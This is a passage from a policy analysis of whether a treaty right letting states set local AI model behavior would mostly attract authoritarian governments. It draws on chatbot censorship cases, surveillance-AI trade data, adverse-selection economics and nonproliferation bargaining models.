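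China would gain little. Chinese developers build models close to the frontier, and Chinese law already binds them, so a treaty would give Beijing no new control over them. Complying with that law does burden them, and Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) described elaborate official reviews of their models, but the worldwide use of Chinese models suggests that the burden is bearable. China might still support the clause for diplomatic reasons, since its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls on everyone to respect other countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws.

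Russia and Iran have the more basic problem of getting a foreign frontier model at all. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in either country. A right to set a model's behavior is useless to a government whose people can't use the model, so both governments would need assured access first. Even with access, Iran might hesitate to depend on a foreign model. A scientist on its national AI platform has said the platform is designed to work if the country is completely cut off from the global internet, and a model hosted abroad would fail in that situation.

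Vietnam already claims authority over foreign chatbots, but a company that dislikes Vietnamese law can leave. A treaty could oblige the company's home government to make it comply and, if the treaty also assured access, to make it stay. Turkey would gain a binding rule on the model that applied before any answer appeared, which is what the Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır had in mind when he warned of preventive censorship. Turkish courts now act after Grok has posted something, and blocking one post doesn't stop the chatbot from giving the same answer to the next person who asks. The courts also can't block private conversations they never see.

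The Emirates would probably gain more than China because they want the best models and have no developer comparable to OpenAI. They are rich enough to negotiate a private deal, as the reported work on an Emirati ChatGPT suggests, so the right would mainly replace such a deal with a guarantee. OpenAI can change its policies and Washington can restrict exports, but a treaty obligation would be harder to withdraw. A poor authoritarian state has less to bargain with, so the right would give it something it could not buy. But if its main interest is political, an adapted open-weight model may be good enough.

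How much any government would gain from the right would also depend on the treaty. Under a general halt, open-weight models already published would stay fairly close to the frontier, since the frontier would stop moving. Under the Forethought plan, the founding countries would keep building better models while outsiders stayed below a ceiling. Homemade and open-weight substitutes would fall further behind each year, so the right to adjust the founders' models would become more valuable.

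Premise 1 is therefore weaker than it looks from the record of censorship. The government with the most elaborate controls would gain little in practice, and governments that want both control and a class of model they cannot build would gain more.

### Evidence from trade in surveillance AI

No comparable figures exist for chatbots, but economists have measured how regime type relates to demand for facial-recognition AI, which police can use to identify protesters. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, in its latest version (April 2025), covers 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. To find them, Beraja, Kao and colleagues started with sources that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, collected for a 2019 report. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies named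 there and of others in a financial database. The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies.

They classify importers by Polity score, a scale of political institutions that runs from −10 to 10. Countries with at least 7 count as mature democracies, and the rest form a single group of autocracies and weak democracies. On a simple count, mature democracies bought more, with an average of 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for the other group. But they are also richer. The economists therefore control for the size of each economy and the distance between the two countries, and compare surveillance AI with other advanced technologies. In simplified form, their equation is

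trade = β0 + β1 × (autocracy or weak democracy) + β2 × (surveillance AI) + β3 × (both) + controls

Here "trade" is 1 if one country exports a given technology to another and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β1 is −0.038, so autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import advanced technologies other than surveillance AI from a given country. The estimate of β3 is 0.033, with a standard error of 0.007, so the gap for surveillance AI was only about 0.5 percentage points.

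Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but that holds only relative to their other imports. These governments were about as likely to buy surveillance AI as mature democracies of similar wealth (the two coefficients sum to −0.005).

Regime type made a much bigger difference to purchases from China. Autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to import Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other advanced technologies. This time the absolute difference is almost as large, because China sold other technologies about equally to both groups. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 10 points. American exports had no detectable bias toward either group.

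The timing of purchases is better evidence of motive. When political unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the controls. The lower estimate is only marginally significant. There was no similar rise before the unrest, in mature democracies, or in imports of American surveillance AI. Governments facing unrest therefore seem to have sought out Chinese surveillance AI in particular.

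Purchases during unrest were also associated with a decline in the quality of elections. Beraja and colleagues do not treat the equipment as the cause, since a government that is tightening control may both buy more of it and weaken elections. One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

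If demand for control over chatbots follows the same pattern, democracies and authoritarian states would be similarly interested in adapting models generally, and authoritarian states would be more interested in versions suited to repression, especially during unrest. That fits the distinction between mild and severe forms of the right, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

Governments also use cameras to catch thieves, so buying them doesn't show that a government wants to repress people. People in the street can't opt out of state-run cameras, but they can choose which chatbot to use and stop using one they distrust. Trade also depends on what sellers offer, and Beraja and colleagues cannot rule out that Beijing subsidizes sales to friendly autocracies. Their data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Because they group weak democracies with autocracies, their result may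 partly describe states that Freedom House would rate Partly Free.

Among the few Chinese camera deals with a known value, the median was $22.5 million. To gain the right under the treaty, a state would have to promise not to build frontier AI, and camera sales can't show whether a government would accept that condition.

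## What democracies and partly free states would gain

Premise 2 of the objection is that democratic governments place little value on the right. Elected governments do try to direct how AI models behave, whether to prevent harm, protect a language or culture, keep out foreign propaganda or win political arguments. But they have mostly done so under their own laws, and they could ask for other benefits in a treaty, so their interest in AI behavior does not by itself refute the premise.

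### Grok's sexual deepfakes

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X had Grok undress real women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so a day later. They were the first countries to block the whole chatbot, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices to the companies behind Grok and found their replies inadequate, Fortune (2026) reported. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January. All three governments demanded safeguards to stop users from making such images.

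The Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* rejects religion as the explanation for the bans in mostly Muslim Indonesia and Malaysia and the mostly Catholic Philippines, partly because other religious societies with the same problem did not act as aggressively. Indonesia's minister spoke of human rights, dignity and safety. Malaysia's complaint was somewhat broader, covering obscene and "grossly offensive" images as well as nonconsensual ones.

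The bans quickly won promises from X. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in late January after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). On 1 February an Indonesian official announced that Indonesia would also restore access because X had promised to obey the country's laws, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

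India left Grok running, but its demands concerned the system's design as well as individual posts. *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (Sinha, 2026) says that the IT ministry wrote to X on 2 January and gave it 72 hours to report what it had done. The ministry wanted an audit of how Grok handles prompts and generates images. X blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to government sources quoted in *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (Sam, 2026). X has since hidden adult content in general from users in India, a step that Deccan Herald's *IT Rules 2021* links to the same pressure. The campaign against non-consensual images therefore seems to have led X to restrict consensual ones too.

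Britain obtained changes that its law may not have let it demand. The media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January and by October 2026 had not decided whether X had broken the law. Ofcom could not investigate how the separate Grok app creates illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. But after talks with Ofcom, Grok's developer stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the app. It also stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Both changes are localization in the strict sense because they apply to one country.

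The European Commission announced on 26 January that it would investigate whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). European Union lawmakers then banned AI systems that undress people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

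Freedom House rates Britain and most EU members Free, and the four Asian countries Partly Free. All of them were mainly concerned about harm to identifiable people, though Malaysia and India were also somewhat concerned about public decency. Elon Musk called the British government "fascist" and accused it of stifling free speech, but few opponents of censorship would object to a rule against sexual images of children. A behavior-setting right limited to such harms would appeal to many democracies, though the Grok cases suggest they can often get what they want without it.

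### Political answers in the United States and India

The American government has asked for political changes to AI models, but as a customer. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and are politically neutral. The models must not favor "ideological dogmas", and Trump's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He complains of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders when it drew them.

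A developer may still build an ideological judgment into a model if users ask for it or can readily see it. The developer can meet the neutrality condition by disclosing documents such as the model's hidden instructions or specification, and need not disclose the weights. The order covers only federal purchases, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else, but one that prefers to maintain a single model might make the changes for all its users. The demand is political even though its stated aim is neutrality, because officials decide what counts as dogma.

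India's government has objected to particular chatbot answers. In February 2024, someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been accused of pursuing policies that some experts call fascist, according to Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*. A minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google of breaking India's internet rules. Days later, the government told companies to get permission before launching "unreliable" AI tools and to prevent answers that were illegal or threatened the integrity of elections.

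Lawyers told Scroll.in that the rule the minister cited covers material from third parties, not a chatbot's own answers. The government dropped the permission requirement within about two weeks. In March 2024 Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers about Indian elections. The minister's complaint may have had little to do with this, because Google had announced similar limits for the American elections in December 2023.

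A year later, a satirical account asked Grok whether Modi or the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi was more honest. Grok named Gandhi and said it was not afraid of Modi, according to the German broadcaster DW. No government order against that answer is publicly known. India's record is thus uneven, and milder than that of Turkey, whose courts have blocked Grok's posts for insulting the president. But it still shows that an elected government can want the kind of control that the objection attributes to authoritarian ones.

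### National models in Taiwan and Ukraine

Taiwan and Ukraine have a different reason to care how AI answers political questions, because each faces a larger neighbor that denies its separate nationhood and produces a great deal of text.

In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, published a small Chinese-language model and withdrew it within days. When users asked who led their country, it named Xi Jinping, and it gave China's National Day instead of Taiwan's. The researchers had adapted Meta's Llama 2 using training material from China, converted into the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Most written Chinese comes from the mainland, so this could happen without anyone planting propaganda.

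Taiwan's science council released a version of its national model, TAIDE, in April 2024. Its developers built it on Llama and trained it further on Taiwanese text. In early 2025 the government banned its agencies from using DeepSeek on security grounds. Taiwan's demands concerned national security and culture, and it addressed them to its own researchers and officials.

Ukraine's digital ministry and the telecommunications company Kyivstar are developing a national model based on Google's open-weight Gemma, which they chose in December 2025. Officials want a model that handles the Ukrainian language and Ukrainian law well and keeps sensitive data inside the country. Another argument for the model is defense against Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites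 about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues later tested four chatbots and found that only about 5 percent of answers repeated such claims. They attributed these answers to a shortage of reliable sources on obscure topics, not to successful manipulation. Chatbots do repeat Russian propaganda, but how often depends heavily on the questions they are asked.

Freedom House rates Taiwan Free and Ukraine Partly Free. Both obtained a national model by adapting American open weights, without a treaty. The right would also give them influence over chatbots that many of their citizens use but whose weights they do not have, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. For example, Ukraine could require those chatbots to draw on Ukrainian sources about the war. That could improve accuracy, but it could also suppress honest reporting on Ukraine's own conduct.

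The right could harm Taiwan. Most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, so it might be unable to sign the treaty. China, which claims the island, could then argue that a right over AI "within its territory" includes Taiwan. Russia could make a similar claim about the parts of Ukraine it occupies. Unless negotiators excluded disputed territory from the clause, the democracies with the strongest security reason to want control over AI would have good reason to oppose it.

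### Dependence and the June 2026 suspension

These cases show what governments have asked of AI models, but not how they rank control over behavior against other benefits. The closest evidence comes from a workshop that Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment held on 17 June 2026 with experts from civil society, industry and academia. Its memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, says countries want AI sovereignty for two main reasons. They want to manage their dependence on foreign AI, including the risk that foreign companies extract value from their data and labor, and they want AI that suits local contexts.

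The second driver resembles the mild form of the right, which counts against Premise 2. But the memo describes countries pursuing it mainly by building cheaper multilingual models or modifying open ones, and does not mention orders to foreign developers. The memo also summarizes expert discussion rather than a survey of governments, so it cannot show how much any government would give up for better local fit.

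Dependence became a more urgent concern that month. An American directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch", Stanford FSI reports, though the models' dangerous capabilities also attracted some attention.

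The suspension raised the value of assured access because businesses and ministries had now experienced a risk that was previously hypothetical. Leicht's essay *Import Imperatives*, written before the suspension, distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI: a supplier can raise prices, it can ration service when computing capacity is short, or the supplier's government can cut a country off completely. Leicht called the third a "nuclear option" because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility. The United States has now used a version of it, although the suspension was temporary and also affected Americans.

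None of Leicht's three risks concerns what a model says. A government that fears them would ask for guaranteed supply, a choice of suppliers or its own computing capacity, and a right to set behavior would provide none of these. If governments had to choose between access and the right to set behavior in a negotiation, most democracies would probably choose access.

A Stanford FSI memo describes a possible bargain in which the United States would offer assured access in exchange for safety commitments. It expresses doubt that other countries would trust an American promise, or that countries with little to offer in return could get one. Arguments about catastrophic risk also often carry little weight in countries more worried about jobs and growth, according to the memo. These problems would make it harder to persuade countries to join any treaty based on access and give negotiators a reason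 to look for additional inducements.

Assured access could make the right more valuable, because a country that has given up building frontier models and runs its schools and public offices on foreign ones has more reason to care how they behave. Brookings warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI could constrain a country's culture and politics as well as its industry. It proposes that countries such as Japan and France share the cost of large training runs while each keeps control over language and applications. Under that plan, countries would have control over behavior in addition to a secure supply.

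*Chatham House*'s approach to the problem is more general.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from a British institute, sets out four strategies: specializing in one part of the AI supply chain, siding with one of the two AI powers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or using AI from several of them. A country with several suppliers can drop a model whose answers it dislikes, so it has some influence over how AI behaves there even without a legal right to set that behavior.

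### What domestic law already provides

Governments with large markets need the right least. The EU could ban undressing tools because few AI companies want to lose its customers, and Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. India has a similar advantage, so for both, the treaty would largely restate a power they already have and use.

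Small markets are in a weaker position because a company can leave. Even Canada, with about 40 million people, lost a service this way in 2023. It passed a law that would have made Meta pay for news, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead. The right combined with assured access would remove that threat for Estonia or Botswana, as it would for Vietnam.

Larger states could also gain some protection from American pressure. Vergnolle describes intense US pressure on European regulators to relax their enforcement of the Digital Services Act, and the Commission's Grok investigation was still open in December 2026. Sinha attributes the Indian ministry's measured tone toward X partly to the same political climate. If the United States had signed a treaty recognizing each state's authority over local AI behavior, it would find it harder to justify tariffs or other retaliation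 against a government that used this authority. This protection may be the right's most valuable benefit to the EU, which has plenty of law but faces political pressure when enforcing it.

### Free-speech limits

Many democracies could not use the severe forms of the right even if a treaty granted them. A treaty adds to a government's powers in relation to other states, but does not usually release it from its own constitution. The US Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

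The First Amendment would probably stop the federal government from dictating the political answers that AI models give the public. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a state may not override private platforms' editorial choices to correct the balance of opinion. Courts may not treat chatbots the same way. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbot's output was protected speech. The government has more freedom when it buys a model for its own use, which helps explain why Trump's order covers procurement.

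European governments have more room to restrict expression. The European Convention on Human Rights permits restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a recognized aim and are necessary in a democratic society. The EU's General Court relied on similar principles in 2022 when it upheld a ban on the Russian broadcaster RT. Courts might therefore uphold a narrow rule against wartime propaganda, but they should reject one that protected a prime minister from criticism.

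Indian courts have also limited government control of online speech. In 2023 the government gave itself the power to set up a fact-checking unit that could label online statements about the government's work as false. Platforms that left those statements up risked losing their legal protection. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024. A similar power over chatbots would probably face the same challenge.

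These guarantees make political control less valuable to democracies, as Premise 2 implies. They have much less effect on rules about language, emergency numbers or sexual images of children.

American law could reduce the right's value to every other state as well. Most frontier developers outside China are American, so the United States would have to make them obey foreign governments' rules. A company could object that its own government was forcing it to censor. Congress has already shown some hostility to enforcing foreign limits on speech. A 2010 law requires American courts to refuse to enforce foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. A treaty might avoid the problem if it only barred the United States from obstructing foreign rules and did not require it to enforce them, but small countries would then lose much of the protection they need.

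### Neglected languages and imported values

The case for a higher valuation is strongest in countries whose languages developers serve poorly. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model correctly answered about 92 percent of questions on a general-knowledge test in English, but about 75 percent on a Yoruba translation. Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, most of them in Nigeria, which Freedom House rates Partly Free. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but a test of factual knowledge can miss bad grammar, the wrong form of address or ignorance of local institutions.

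Developers sometimes fix such problems voluntarily. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, persuaded OpenAI to work with local volunteers on GPT-4's Icelandic in 2023, and Estonia later got help with its school app. Countries without such access have to wait until a company decides their language is worth the expense. With a right to demand competent Yoruba, the Nigerian government would make that decision instead of the company.

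A right to set local AI behavior would not by itself supply the text or trained reviewers needed to improve a model in local languages. Someone would have to pay for them, and a treaty that guaranteed good service in several hundred languages without a budget would mostly lead to disputes about what counts as competent service. Nigeria might benefit more from money for language data than from legal authority.

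The second reason to want the right is that AI models can reflect foreign values. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with value surveys from 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer like a person from a particular country or territory brought their answers closer to the local survey results in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

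Their result supports both sides. It shows that developers' products carry a recognizable set of values, and a country that had given up its own frontier models could not easily replace those values. It also shows that a single instruction, which users can write themselves, removes some of the bias. A government would still add something by changing the default for users who never think to write one.

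Bias can also be insulting. Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) reports complaints that Google's AI search summaries responded differently to questions about Indian men than to questions about other nationalities. A government that demanded a correction would be protecting its citizens from a stereotype and would not need to suppress anything true.

But trying to correct a chatbot's cultural bias can introduce errors, as the Indian chatbot Krutrim shows. When asked whether India was a country before British rule, Krutrim said it was, while ChatGPT said it was not a single unified country in the modern sense. Krutrim's founder presented the difference as a reason to build Indian AI. A historian told Scroll.in that Krutrim was wrong. People can ignore Krutrim because it is a private product, but a government with a binding right could require every chatbot in India to give Krutrim's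 answer.

### Who would use the right after an election

A treaty would grant the right to "the state", but a particular official or body would have to use it. Those who have acted in existing cases vary widely. Trump acted by executive order, Chandrasekhar by a ministerial complaint, and Ofcom as a regulator with some independence from ministers. Estonia's education ministry worked with university researchers. In Germany, the federal government might not be the right body, because broadcasting law belongs mainly to the individual states, an arrangement meant to prevent a return to central control of the media.

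Who sets the rules matters because ministers benefit personally from flattering chatbot answers. A parliament could reserve the power for itself, or give it to an independent regulator that had to publish each rule and defend it in court. These safeguards would slow the government down and give opponents a chance to block its rules, so the politicians most interested in controlling chatbots would have the least reason to adopt the safeguards.

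Elections change what a government wants. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 directed agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and six months later he treated DEI as a source of distortion in AI models. In Poland, the Law and Justice party brought public television under political control after winning the 2015 election, and the next government replaced the broadcaster's management within days of taking office in December 2023. Under a right to set local AI behavior, a developer might have to reverse a model's political instructions every few years.

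A party that expects to lose office sometimes should take this into account. Suppose it expects to govern for a share *p* of the treaty's life. Each year it gains *g* if it controls the chatbots' political line and loses *h* if its rivals do. The right is then worth, on average per year,

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

If two parties each expect to govern half the time, and each loses as much from the other's control as it gains from its own, the right is worth nothing to either. A ruler who expects never to leave office (*p* close to 1) keeps nearly all of the gain. This gives authoritarian governments a reason to value political control more highly than democratic ones do, even if democratic politicians are no more principled than authoritarian rulers.

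A party loses nothing when its rivals use the mild forms of control, such as making a chatbot speak better Yoruba or give the correct emergency number, and its voters benefit whoever is in power. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for control over political answers but much weaker for language, safety and local services, especially in small countries that companies can ignore without losing much.

Politicians do not always think as far ahead as the formula assumes. Chandrasekhar attacked Gemini's answer roughly two months before a general election, when a party has the most to gain from a favorable chatbot and the least reason to worry about how a later government might use the same power.

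## How the offer would change who joins

Premise 3 is that the right would bring in mostly authoritarian states. This concerns only governments whose decision to join would depend on the right, so evidence of what each regime group wants can't settle it. The premise assumes that the treaty would suffer from adverse selection, a problem economists first studied in the markets for used cars and insurance.

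### Adverse selection in markets

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how bad goods can drive good ones off the market. In its example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car should sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they will pay only what a car of average quality is worth to them. At a price of 1, owners sell only cars of quality 1 or less. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to buyers, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars and the average falls again, so no car sells at any price.

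Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first, so those who remain cost more to cover on average. According to a textbook he quotes, adverse selection is possible whenever customers can choose whether to buy. States can choose whether to sign a treaty, so that condition holds here.

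Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what insurers would do if they couldn't tell careful drivers from reckless ones. Suppose an accident costs $100, and half of all drivers are careful, with a 10 percent chance of an accident, while the other half are reckless, with a 30 percent chance. An insurer must charge everyone $20 for full cover to break even. A rival can then offer half cover for $7. Many careful drivers will switch, because full cover costs them $10 more than they expect to claim and half cover only $2 more. Reckless drivers will stay, because full cover is a bargain for them. The first insurer then pays out $30 for every $20 it collects from them.

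Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that no single policy can survive this competition. If the market settles at all, it settles on two policies, with reckless drivers choosing full cover at a high price and careful drivers choosing partial cover at a low one. The careful drivers are worse off than they would be without the reckless ones, because they can't get full cover at a fair price, and the reckless drivers gain nothing from that loss.

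### Where the analogy fails

Treaty negotiators can mostly tell which governments are authoritarian, apart from disputed cases near the boundary, whereas an insurer can't tell which customers are reckless. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that if insurers knew each customer's risk, the market would split into a submarket for each risk level. Negotiators could do something similar by offering different governments different terms, or by refusing some of them the right. If the offer did draw in many governments that censor, it would be because the negotiators had chosen to allow it.

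Negotiators can't observe how much a government values the right, how much it would lose by giving up frontier AI, or whether it intends to cheat. Governments also have a reason to exaggerate that loss to get better terms.

The harm also falls on different people. A reckless driver costs the insurer money, and the insurer passes some of the cost on to its other customers. When an authoritarian government uses the right to suppress criticism, most of the harm falls on its own residents, who are not parties to the treaty and had no say in it. The other members may even be safer, because one more state has given up frontier AI. So the treaty need not collapse as Akerlof's car market does. But because member governments don't suffer from a harmful clause, they could leave it in place for decades, whereas an insurer that loses money changes its policy.

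The situation would be closer to Akerlof's problem if democracies left because governments that censor had joined. Voters might object to a treaty that serves dictators, and a government that was barely willing to sign might then refuse. But democracies already share many treaties with authoritarian states, so the critic has to explain why this clause would drive them out.

### Censors, costless members and cheats

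"The wrong members" can mean states that would use the right for repression, states that give up nothing, or states that would break their promise. A remedy that addresses one of these groups may do nothing about another.

A state that could never build frontier AI loses nothing by promising not to. Spaniel (2019), who models deals to buy out nuclear programs, finds that when a weapon costs enough to build, states decide against it without any concession, so offering them one adds no restraint. Such a state's signature can still be useful. Coe et al. argue that the superpowers could force a few states to comply with nuclear nonproliferation only if most complied voluntarily. Likewise, if many states that can't build frontier AI joined an AI treaty, its enforcers would have fewer countries to worry about.

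Regime ratings reveal least about cheating. Solingen (1995), in *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, distinguishes formal commitment, such as ratifying a treaty, from effective commitment, and remarks that "Iraq is no Costa Rica". *Freedom in the World* would help tell the two countries apart, but it doesn't measure whether a government is hiding a data center. Inspections address cheating more directly. Benson and Wen (2012) compare a model in which governments can arm secretly with one in which inspectors can verify what they do, and find that inspections usually make peace and nonproliferation more likely.

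The right could either reduce or increase cheating. A government that can make foreign models follow its line has one less reason to build its own. But if the right let its engineers take part in post-training, they might gain skills or access that would help a secret program. Nuclear history gives some grounds for concern. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races, cites evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. One of the studies it cites also found that joining the NPT made a weapons program less likely. If the right covered only filters and hidden instructions, it would transfer much less know-how.

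### When the right changes a decision

A simple rule helps to work out who would join because of the right. Let *a* be the value of the treaty's other benefits to a state, *c* the cost of forgoing frontier AI, and *v* the added value of the right. The state joins if

*a* + *v* ≥ *c*

Here *a* includes only the benefits a state gets by joining. If a halt makes everyone safer, states that don't join are safer too, so that safety counts toward *a* only to the extent that a state's own signature makes the halt more likely to hold.

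A marginal joiner is a state for which *a* falls short of *c*, but by no more than *v*. The six states below and their numbers are invented.

| State | *a* | *c* | *v* | Joins without the right | Joins with the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with a frontier program | 4 | 20 | 3 | No | No |
| Rich autocracy with computing power | 5 | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Poor autocracy | 3 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
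| Capable democracy | 6 | 8 | 1 | No | No |
| Small democracy | 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Partly free state | 5 | 6 | 2 | No | Yes |

The rich autocracy and the partly free state join only because the treaty offers the right. Only one of these two states is an autocracy, although all three autocracies value the right more than any other state does, as Premise 1 claims. The poor autocracy values it as much as the rich one but would have joined anyway, and the autocracy with a frontier program would need a far larger inducement.

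The poor autocracy and the small democracy would have joined without the right, but they get it too. This matters for Premise 4 because a critic who counts only marginal joiners will find one new authoritarian member, although the right puts chatbots under official control in two autocracies. Counting new members can therefore understate the harm to residents, while the treaty gains a member with substantial computing power.

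Small changes in the numbers can alter the result. The rich autocracy needs *v* to be at least 2. If it could get most of what it wanted through a private deal with a developer, as the Emirates may have done, its *v* might be only 1 and it would stay out, leaving the partly free state as the only marginal joiner. The capable democracy also needs a *v* of 2, and protection against American retaliation for enforcing its own AI rules might add the one unit it lacks. If it did, and the rich autocracy still joined, the right would bring in one state from each regime group.

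The other terms of the treaty matter as much. If they were worth 2 units more to everyone, every state except the autocracy with a frontier program would join without the right, and granting it would only benefit states that would have joined anyway. A higher limit on permitted training would lower *c* and could have the same effect. A very strict treaty would raise *c*, perhaps so far that no state would join because of the right.

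Premise 3 therefore depends on which governments are close to a decision. These are probably states with a good deal of money or computing power but no frontier program, including Gulf monarchies and democracies such as Japan, South Korea, France and Canada. If the democracies care little about the right and the monarchies care a great deal, the governments it persuades to join could well be mostly authoritarian. Whether this is true of real states is conjecture, because nobody has measured how much either group cares about the right.

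### Letting states choose their benefit

In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of insurance, customers choose from a menu of contracts and reveal their risk type by their choice (Picard 2009). A treaty could use a menu too. Kaplow (2015) treats nonproliferation agreements as screens and argues that several of them together provide information about what states want.

Suppose each of the six states can choose either the right or extra access to frontier models worth 3 units. The rich autocracy and the poor autocracy choose the right, which is worth 4 units to each. The small democracy and the partly free state choose the access. The capable democracy now joins too and chooses the access, because 6 + 3 exceeds the 8 units it gives up by joining. The treaty then has five members, and only the two autocracies use the right.

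A treaty whose members are mostly not authoritarian can therefore include a right that only authoritarian governments use. In that case, the critic's claim about adverse selection would accurately describe the states that use the right, but not the membership as a whole.

The choice looks less attractive when compared with giving every state the access. Three extra units of access, with no right on offer, would bring in the same five states, including the rich autocracy (5 + 3 is more than 7). The choice saves the frontier states money, since they supply three packages of access instead of five, but it does so by letting two autocracies control what chatbots tell their people. That is hard to defend unless access is very scarce or the rich autocracy doubts that it will last. Such doubts would be reasonable after the American suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the rich autocracy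 valued the access at only 1 unit, it would stay out unless it got the right.

The states' choices also depend on how much access, the alternative to the right, is worth. If access were worth 1 unit, the partly free state would take the right and the capable democracy would stay out. If it were worth 5 units, no state would take the right.

Sorting works only if a state can't have both benefits. Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that each customer buys only one insurance policy, and admit that this assumption is objectionable. A rich autocracy, unlike a poor one, could take the right from the treaty and buy extra access from a developer.

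A government's choice also shows how much it values the right, but not why. Nigeria might choose it because it wants AI that is competent in Yoruba, and a monarchy might choose it to silence critics. If negotiators assumed that every government that chose the right wanted to censor, they would misjudge Nigeria, and governments like Nigeria's might avoid the right so that they aren't suspected of censorship.

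### Bargaining with states that could build

The joining rule takes each state's costs as given. Formal models of nonproliferation deals treat such costs as the result of earlier decisions, and they also cover whether either side would keep its word.

Stafford and Trager model two states that can each choose to do AI research in every period. Research costs money, sometimes yields a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. One state starts ahead. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, which brings lasting benefits to the state that reaches it first and lasting harm to the other. The states can make a deal in which the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the deal, both stop cooperating for good.

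Such a deal can fail because the states are too close together or too far apart. In one computed case, it works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. High stakes can help because they make the leader more afraid of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1 in that case, no gap allowed a deal.

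This suggests that frontier states would have little selfish reason to offer anything to members that give up nothing by joining. In the model, however, when accidents would do great harm, the leader may share technology even with a distant laggard to keep it from experimenting. The NPT offered civilian nuclear technology to all its members, but Stafford and Trager think the superpowers made this concession because several states were close to being able to build a bomb. At first, the American and Soviet negotiations dealt only with stopping proliferation. The superpowers began revising the draft in late 1967, after other states called the treaty discriminatory and demanded something in return.

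Stafford and Trager also compare sharing technology with paying the laggard to stay out of the race. Payment works in some cases, including some where sharing does not. But it can fail because the laggard falls further behind while it collects the money, until the leader can stop paying without provoking a race. The laggard foresees this and would defect while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so the deal never starts. Sharing avoids this problem because the laggard can still resume the race.

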